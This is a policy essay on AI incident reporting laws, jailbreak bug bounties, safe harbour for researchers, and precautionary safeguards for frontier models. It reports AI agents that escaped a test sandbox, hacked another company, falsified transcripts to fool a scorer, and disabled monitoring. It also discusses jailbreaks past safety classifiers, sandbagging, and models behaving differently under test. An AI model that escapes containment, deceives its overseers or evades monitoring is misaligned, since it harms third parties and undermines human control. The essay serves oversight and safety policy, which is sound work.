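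Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the law that went further, covering events that suggested a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That version would have covered many near misses. California legislators also narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They made this and other changes to address opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

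If the definition were so broad that companies had to report every odd action by a model, they would send thousands of trivial reports and officials might miss the important one. Agreeing on a definition can also take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of what companies must report.

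### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, attacked another company for more than two days and read its data. Few incidents better show what an incident-reporting law for frontier AI should cover, but three of SB 53's four categories clearly don't apply to it.

| SB 53's categories | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
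| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last category requires no injury. The agents' falsified transcripts and unauthorized messages sound like deception, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and it isn't obvious that this counts as subverting "controls or monitoring". Exploiting a flaw to reach the internet certainly subverts a control, though it is more like breaking in than deceiving someone.

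The law also excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That wording is narrower than KQED's reading, which would exempt the kind of test OpenAI was running. The test was designed to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment, and OpenAI had not asked the agents to deceive it or to escape.

The remaining requirement is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and about 700 agents had just carried one out. But they were after test answers, and somebody would have to show that the episode made more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses materially more likely. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it didn't have to report, but a cautious lawyer would probably have advised it to anyway.

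State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. This was more than two weeks before OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation described the falsified transcripts, so he may not have taken the falsification into account. By December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether the hack or any other incident that year had to be reported (Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026)).

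A later case is a better candidate for the deception category. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to a state complaint described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the agents did that during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply, and the main question would be how much the behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe.

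The answer under European rules is different but no clearer. A serious cybersecurity breach is reportable under the Code, and a break-in at another company's servers looks like one. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. The case for exemption is stronger for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already available to a few customers, though not necessarily in Europe.

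No filing under SB 53 is publicly known, but outsiders can conclude little from that, because the law exempts reports from public-records requests and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. New York's first is due in 2028. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which members of the public can also file, so Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion itself. But Cal OES has to review only the reports that developers send. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

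The law therefore covers near misses only if they involve deception and show a heightened risk of catastrophe. If an agent openly broke into a hospital's network and left before anyone was hurt, the incident would probably not be reportable, even though hospitals would want to know about it.

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposal to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. Because it says "could", the proposal would also cover some near misses.

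In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the catastrophe threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not cover the Hugging Face case, since nobody was hurt, but Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents of that type.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

The case for collecting reports of near misses depends on near misses being related to disasters. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents would reduce the large ones in proportion. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his records have not survived.

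A falling injury rate does not always mean a lower risk of a major accident. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, even though the site's injury rate had been improving. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken fewer personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them does not stop a tower from being overfilled with fuel, as happened at Texas City.

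A regulator who ranks companies by their number of incidents can even end up ranking the safer ones as more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths, perhaps because the safer airlines noticed and reported more incidents.

At least on railways, studying near misses is a reasonable way to find out what might cause an accident, even if counting them is a poor way to predict when one will happen. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared British railway accidents with near misses and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency with the severity of the outcome.

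Small AI incidents are most useful to study when they share a mechanism with large ones. OpenAI's agents used much the same abilities in May and early July as in the attack on Hugging Face, so those earlier episodes were precursors (observable events that tend to come before a harm). The advice to put glue on pizza isn't a precursor to a biological attack, and a company could eliminate every silly answer without learning whether its model could help make a pathogen. Regulators should therefore prioritize detailed reports of the few near misses that involve a dangerous mechanism over a complete count of everything that goes wrong.

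### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that discloses an incident may lose customers and attract lawsuits, while a competitor that stays silent looks safer. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face intrusion, and attorneys general soon used the incident against it. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16, California sued, alleging that the company had endangered and misled the public.

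The state is suing under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not under SB 53, and its complaint cites OpenAI's own published findings. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has a point about the incentive this creates, because a lawyer at another AI company who read the complaint might well advise publishing less.

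But the complaint also shows why governments can't rely on voluntary disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two totals may rest on different definitions, and no court has tested either. If they are roughly right, the public had heard of only about a third of the incidents, even though OpenAI was unusually open. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

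Aviation regulators encourage reporting by waiving some penalties. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years.

Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents and punished those who didn't. Controllers who reported promptly were promised confidentiality and immunity, except after accidents, gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The country's air traffic service received 15 reports in the year before the law and about 980 in the first year under it. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, and most of the others concerned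 less serious events that controllers had not previously reported. The increase is evidence that people will report incidents if they feel safe doing so, though it doesn't show how many accidents the extra reports prevented.

Immunity also weakens the threat of punishment, which presumably prevents some carelessness, and confidentiality can keep victims from learning what happened to them. Both problems are worse with an AI company than with a pilot. A pilot who makes a mistake may die from it and usually gains nothing by taking the risk, whereas a company can save money by running tests without monitors. If the company were promised immunity for whatever it reports, it could take that risk and avoid punishment by reporting it afterward.

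SB 53 keeps reports confidential but offers no immunity for what they reveal. It protects employees who work on safety if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger, and it requires large developers to let them raise concerns internally and anonymously. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection, which leaves out some of the people who build and run tests for AI companies.

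A sensible compromise would be to make reports compulsory and protect individuals, as Denmark does, so that an engineer doesn't lose their job for admitting they ignored an alarm. For near misses, the state could also promise not to use a company's report against it if the company files promptly, but could still prosecute on evidence it finds elsewhere. The company would still be liable for harm to others, for recklessness and for hiding an incident. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so it shouldn't have to give up a claim for damages because OpenAI reported the incident promptly.

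## Bug bounties and outside reports of flaws

With a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws before they hurt anyone, whereas companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s, and AI companies now use them to test the safeguards on their models.

The company first announces the program's scope, which is the products and kinds of flaw it covers, and what testers may do. A tester who finds a flaw sends in the steps to reproduce it. Staff check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, pay the reward and fix the flaw. In ordinary software, the tester can often then publish the details so other programmers can learn from them.

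OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March. It covers, for example, text that takes over someone's AI agent and makes it leak that person's information. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but OpenAI runs private bounties for some of the dangerous ones.

Checking reports has become harder now that anyone can produce a convincing false one with AI. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub came to have separate public and private schemes. Jailbreaks need a further check, because instructions that appear dangerous may be vague or wrong. In the experiments behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an AI grader compared each answer with a list of topics that a good answer would cover. It also considered technical depth and whether the steps were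 practical.

### Flaws that work some of the time

A software bug usually does the same thing every time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI therefore pays for reports of attacks that hijack an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious flaws. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

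Repairs are also partial. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Their finding led to the government restrictions that took the model offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. If the block rate were exactly 99 percent and attempts were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. That many attempts might attract attention, though, and Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

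Several companies' models may have the same flaw. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks they had developed on open-weight models also worked on some closed models from other companies. Flaws can also survive from one version to the next. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, two earlier Anthropic models. 0DIN has a commercial interest in jailbreaks, but the large fall reflects well on Anthropic, so that interest probably doesn't explain it.

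### Anthropic's two trials

The best-documented safety bounties tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden material. In both bounties, participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions.

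| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week, February 3–10, 2025 |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One, and one borderline case |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype in the private bounty refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computation to be practical. An improved version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and had no statistically significant effect on refusals of ordinary requests. It cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

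Nobody beat the public challenge, which was about chemical weapons, for the first five days. Then four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a nearly universal one, while the other two had relied on methods too specific to count as universal. It paid the four $55,000 in total, including two prizes it hadn't originally promised.

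Anthropic's automated grader refused to assess about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26 percent of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. That error is small, but a bounty may depend on one or two successes among thousands of attempts, so someone has to check the close cases by hand.

### The bounties since then

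Anthropic and OpenAI both went on to run bounties for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Anthropic ended one in May 2025 and moved its participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is now permanent and gives accepted testers free access to Anthropic's latest model and classifiers. OpenAI started with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, and continued with the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it made its programme permanent too and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

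| Biological-risk bounty | What testers had to do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Answer ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | Answer ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 in one product, April 2026 | Answer five questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards, July 2026 | Defeat a set biosafety challenge with a universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
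| Anthropic, latest model, ongoing | Find a new universal jailbreak that gives detailed answers | $35,000 |

Google's AI bounty pays up to $30,000 for security flaws but doesn't cover problems with content, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. A jailbreak that only extracted dangerous information would probably not qualify.

Since mid-2026, Anthropic has also accepted reports of jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. In October the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several leading companies (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Such a contest is more likely than a single company's bounty to show whether one technique works on several companies' models.

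### What an unclaimed reward shows

Anthropic's private bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of testing, but this does not prove that the prototype was secure. The system in the public challenge yielded one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, 3,000 hours of testing would still have found nothing about 44 percent of the time, or about 20 percent if the challenge's borderline case counts as a success. Under the 3/n rule for clean records, no success in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours.

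These figures rest on the assumption that every hour has an equal and independent chance of success, which is wrong. An expert achieves more in an hour than a beginner, and someone who has worked on a system for weeks can build on what they learned. The private bounty's participants averaged about 16 hours each. A criminal group that expected to make money from a jailbreak, or a government that wanted a weapon, could spend far longer.

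The size of the reward affects who takes part. The $20,000 prize comes to about $5.40 for each hour participants spent on the public challenge. Many of them presumably took part for fun or to build a reputation, but people with rare skills have better-paid work. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times its reward for a biological jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of work need different skills, but a researcher who can do both has a financial reason to choose security.

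The rules can also make a bounty harder than a real attack. In the GPT-5.5 bounty, testers had to use one product, start a new conversation and answer all five questions with a single prompt, without setting off OpenAI's moderation. A real attacker could use a different prompt for each question and might need only one answer. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's private bounty sought only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. In the GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI offered $10,000 for answering every question using several prompts, which partly meets this objection.

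Anthropic's public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and closed the gaps those users found.

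An unclaimed reward is evidence that a particular group of people didn't break the safeguard in a given time and under given rules. To judge how strong the evidence is, outsiders need to know how many people took part, how experienced they were and how long they tried. Anthropic published the number of participants and an estimate of their hours for both of its trials. OpenAI's announcement of the $50,000 reward gave no results from the earlier bounties. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, or because it wanted better testers.

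A claimed bounty is much easier to interpret than an unclaimed one, because it proves that someone can break the safeguard. It also gives the developer a specific flaw to repair.

### Testing for severe misuse

A developer can't wait for a biological attack to find out whether its safeguards work. In a bug bounty, testers can try to get the information an attacker would want, so the developer can find failures in its safeguards without anyone carrying out an attack. Bounties are therefore useful for precaution as well as for observe and mitigate. A successful jailbreak is a precursor to severe misuse, and the developer can look for jailbreaks before release or while only a few people can use the model.

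Bounties can also test monitoring, which is one of the stated aims of Anthropic's permanent programme. When a tester reports a successful jailbreak, Anthropic can check whether its monitors detected the attempt. Ordinary monitoring can't provide this check, because the developer doesn't know what its detectors missed.

The test itself still carries some danger, since a successful participant may end up with harmful information. This is a good reason to vet participants and choose the questions carefully. A bounty for jailbreaks also tests only whether people can get past the safeguards, not whether the answers would enable someone to build a weapon or whether a model might pursue harmful goals of its own. And it offers little reassurance about an open-weight model, because users can run it without the classifiers.

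### Secrecy and better offers

Anthropic and OpenAI require participants in their biosecurity bug bounties to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI models than for ordinary software. Fixes to models are often incomplete, so publishing a jailbreak may help people find a variation that still works, or use it on another company's model. But secrecy also keeps other developers from learning about a flaw they may share, and outsiders have to trust the company's account of how well its safeguards performed. If the company ignores a report, a participant who has signed the confidentiality agreement can't easily warn anyone else.

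iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a researcher's claim that a jailbreak described in July still worked in December and that Anthropic hadn't answered messages about it. This is one person's account, and a company that receives many reports may reasonably set some aside. But Anthropic had said in June that it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels for such reports around the clock.

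A flaw can also be worth more to a criminal than to the company that made the model. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. The seller of such a tool can earn money from the same flaw repeatedly, while a bounty pays once. Companies need to make honest reporting worth the trouble, but they don't have to outbid every criminal, because most researchers would never sell to one. If a researcher reports the flaw that a criminal's product relies on, the repair may also ruin that product, though an incomplete repair may only make the criminal change it.

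### Safe harbour and coordinated disclosure

Most people who come across a flaw aren't in a private bug bounty program. Testing a model's safeguards often breaks the company's terms of service, and the company can close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies deter safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the same safe harbor proposal, Shayne Longpre added that some researchers fear hurting their chances of getting a job at these companies.

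A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do research in good faith and follow certain rules. Security researchers have had some protection since 2022, when the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it wasn't written for someone who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous text. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

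Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers report flaws on a standard form and follow shared rules of conduct. They asked companies to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to give the people who send them a legal safe harbour. They also called for a shared system to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers.

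Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's public bounty accepts safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, and Anthropic accepts reports of biological jailbreaks that people find on social media or forums. Google says its usual practices on good-faith research and coordinated disclosure also apply to AI (*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which CyberScoop describes as an attempt to give AI researchers the kind of protection security researchers have. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of a company that has adopted it.

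A broad safe harbour makes most sense for flaws that researchers can study without endangering anyone, such as bias or an agent that leaks the researcher's own test data. It is harder to justify for flaws involving biological weapons, because someone who wanted the information could claim to be a researcher. For those flaws, private bounties with vetted participants are probably better, provided somebody outside the company also sees the results.

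Passing reports between companies may be the hardest part. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers secretly prepared fixes and released them together, but details of the flaw leaked within two weeks, before everyone had installed the fixes. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, sees the same difficulties in a set of software flaws disclosed in October, and expects many more such cases as people use AI to examine widely shared code. With a jailbreak, the companies may not be able to prepare a complete fix.

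They also have to agree on what counts as a serious flaw, and they didn't with Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on bounties, read the report that worried the government. Anthropic had shown it to her but wasn't paying her. Willison (2026) quotes her view that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence. Anthropic's own tests supported Alex Stamos's argument that other available models posed the same risks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects to recalling a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak, and acknowledges that someone will probably find a universal one eventually.

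Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating, from 0 to 4, depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. Developers may raise the rating if they won't have a fix soon, but can't lower it below the calculated score.

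Under this scale, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. If a jailbroken model had discovered the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could find it, the rating would have been high. Today it would be 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This makes sense for deciding which reports to handle first, but a developer could also leave a gap in its safeguards because a competitor's model has the same abilities. If the competitor reasoned the same way, neither would have much reason to close its gap.

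## Using observation inside a precautionary regime

A developer can watch for precursors to severe harm, such as a jailbreak that no one has yet used in an attack, a test in which a model breaks into well-protected software, or an agent that gets out of its sandbox. It must never wait to see the severe harm itself, but it can use these precursors to decide which safeguards to require and to check whether they work.

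Earlier precursors give more time to react, but they are less certain signs of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most dangerous capabilities, names two signs that AI has begun to improve itself. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The lagging indicator is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. The lagging indicator would be hard to dispute, but by the time OpenAI had confirmed it, the models would be several generations further on.

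A precursor is also useless if nobody acts on it. About two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages, but the work continued.

### From threat model to review

Companies connect precursors to safeguards through a chain of steps. Observation helps at every step, but it always leaves something open.

| Step | What observation adds | What it leaves open |
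|---|---|---|
| Threat model: how the harm could happen | Incident reports reveal methods that attackers already use | Methods nobody has tried |
| Capability evaluation: what the model can do | Outside testers and early users find abilities the developer missed | The most the model could do |
| Capability threshold: the ability that requires stronger safeguards | Near misses can reveal that the threshold is too high | How likely harm is above or below it |
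| Required safeguards | Monitoring records what they block and how often they obstruct honest users | Whether they would stop a more patient attacker |
| Stress test | Bounties bring in people who try to break the safeguards | Whether someone better could succeed |
| Safety case: the argument that the system is safe enough | Records of use can contradict its assumptions | Dangers it has left out |
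| Limited release | Monitoring and partners' reports cover work on real systems | What people without access would do |
| Review | Incidents and false alarms reveal which steps failed | How the next model will behave |

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. It requires a plausible path from the model to the harm and a way to measure the relevant abilities. The harm must be severe, which in this framework means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. This last condition limits tracking to harms for which observe and mitigate fails. OpenAI writes that experience from past deployments is an important source of information on existing risks, but that new risks may need significant safeguards before any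 harm has occurred.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that a capability doesn't have to be measurable to cause severe harm. They are right, and a slow loss of human influence would probably fail OpenAI's measurability test. But a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, including "sandbagging" (a model deliberately underperforming on a test), on a separate research list.

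### What a capability test can rule out

To estimate what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. It runs automated tests first, and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who oversee the framework, can ask for a deeper investigation by experts. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

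The tests are also becoming too easy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

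Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't try hard enough, but a single success proves that it can do the task. Further observation therefore tends to raise estimates of a model's abilities, and a developer whose model scores just below a threshold should expect it to turn out to be above it.

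### What a safety case rests on

OpenAI calls its version of a safety case a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways a severe harm could happen, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence that they work, and estimates the remaining risk. For example, the company might argue that criminals can't get the model to help them, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A bounty tests the claim about help, staged attacks test the claim about monitors, and audits of partners test the claim about access.

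Anthropic has published longer safety arguments about misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, as practice for obligations it might have later. The report concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe.

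By August 2026 the argument had grown to eight main claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that unknown, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The claim about misalignment has four supports, one of which is experience with Anthropic's earlier models. The safety case uses observation from deployment here, but this evidence helps only as far as the new models resemble the old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

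Breaking the argument into claims shows which ones matter most. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment of this pervasive kind. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance a model has it and a 60 percent chance the safeguards would hold. The chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards would fail is then 0.8 percent. If the 2 percent should be 10 percent, that chance rises to 4 percent. The case therefore depends heavily on a claim about the model's hidden tendencies, which ordinary use can't test well, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would behave normally.

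### Safeguards against a danger nobody can rule out

A threshold is simple to apply if the model is clearly above or below it. When the tests don't settle the question, a developer can use provisional precaution, which means switching on the safeguards because it can't rule out the danger, and reconsidering as evidence arrives. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, honest users face needless refusals for a while. If the developer waits for proof and the model is dangerous, someone may use it to do severe harm before the safeguards are on.

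On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It hadn't established that Opus 4 had the capability, but it could no longer rule it out.

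In one small trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, about 2.5 times the 25 percent of those who had only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8. The result was only slightly below that and had a wide margin of error.

The protections included classifiers that blocked dangerous questions about such weapons, and more than a hundred security controls, many of them meant to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic said that acting early would simplify later releases and let it improve the safeguards through experience, including by making them less of a nuisance to users. It was taking precautions against the weapons, and it planned to observe and mitigate flaws in the safeguards as they were used.

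OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

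OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, in addition to the training it had already paused after the Hugging Face incident. By August 18, it was deciding case by case which research could safely resume. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, while a significant number of other Astra projects remained paused. OpenAI wrote that the security work had involved "great cost and delays".

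OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level after all. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have worked with the model for another 25 days under weaker controls. That is a good argument for provisional precaution, although one case can't show how often such alarms are justified.

### Rules that began strict

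Provisional safeguards should be relaxed if the danger proves smaller than feared. The best-known example comes from biology. In 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss how to resume the work, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded.

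The rules banned some experiments and sorted the others by their estimated danger. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories, on a scale from P1 to P4, and sometimes a weakened strain of bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. (Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the similar biosafety levels that American laboratories use today.)

Researchers could test whether the rules were too strict without waiting for an epidemic. They studied the separate steps an epidemic would require, such as whether the laboratory bacteria could survive in the gut or pass on their genes. In one experiment, under P4 containment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed them to mice, which didn't become infected. NIH relaxed the rules substantially from 1979 because of results like this and years of work without a known outbreak. By the early 1980s, most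 of the experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

The precaution had drawbacks, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. He thought the rules had held up useful research for no good reason. But most of the evidence that the danger was small came from experiments done after the rules were in place, so it is a little unfair to judge the people who wrote them in hindsight.

AI developers can use the same method, but getting the same result is harder. The laboratory strain of bacteria stayed much the same from year to year, so a finding about it remained useful. Developers replace their models every few months, and evidence that justifies weaker safeguards for one model may not apply to the next. Unlike bacteria, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

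### A decision about a dangerous model

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help criminals shut down hospitals in several countries. Experts test it on 20 well-protected systems, and it breaks into two of them without help. The company's threshold is the ability to break into "many" such systems, so the model hasn't clearly crossed it. But with better tools the model might break into more, so the company applies the safeguards it would require above the threshold. It isolates its test environments, trains the model to refuse to help with attacks, and adds classifiers and a live monitor that can block actions. It then gives the model to 30 vetted organizations that defend hospitals and other critical networks.

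It should write down the conditions for its next decisions at this point, before customers are waiting. They might look like this.

| Decision | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Widen access | All of these: paid testers can't get a complete attack in an agreed number of hours; the monitor catches 30 staged attacks out of 30; defenders have repaired the worst flaws the model found; an outside reviewer has read the full safety case | The chief executive, only if the safety group and the reviewer agree |
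| Tighten access | Any of these: a jailbreak produces a working attack; new tools make the model much more capable; the monitor misses a staged attack; an agent goes beyond its permitted systems | The safety lead on duty, at once |
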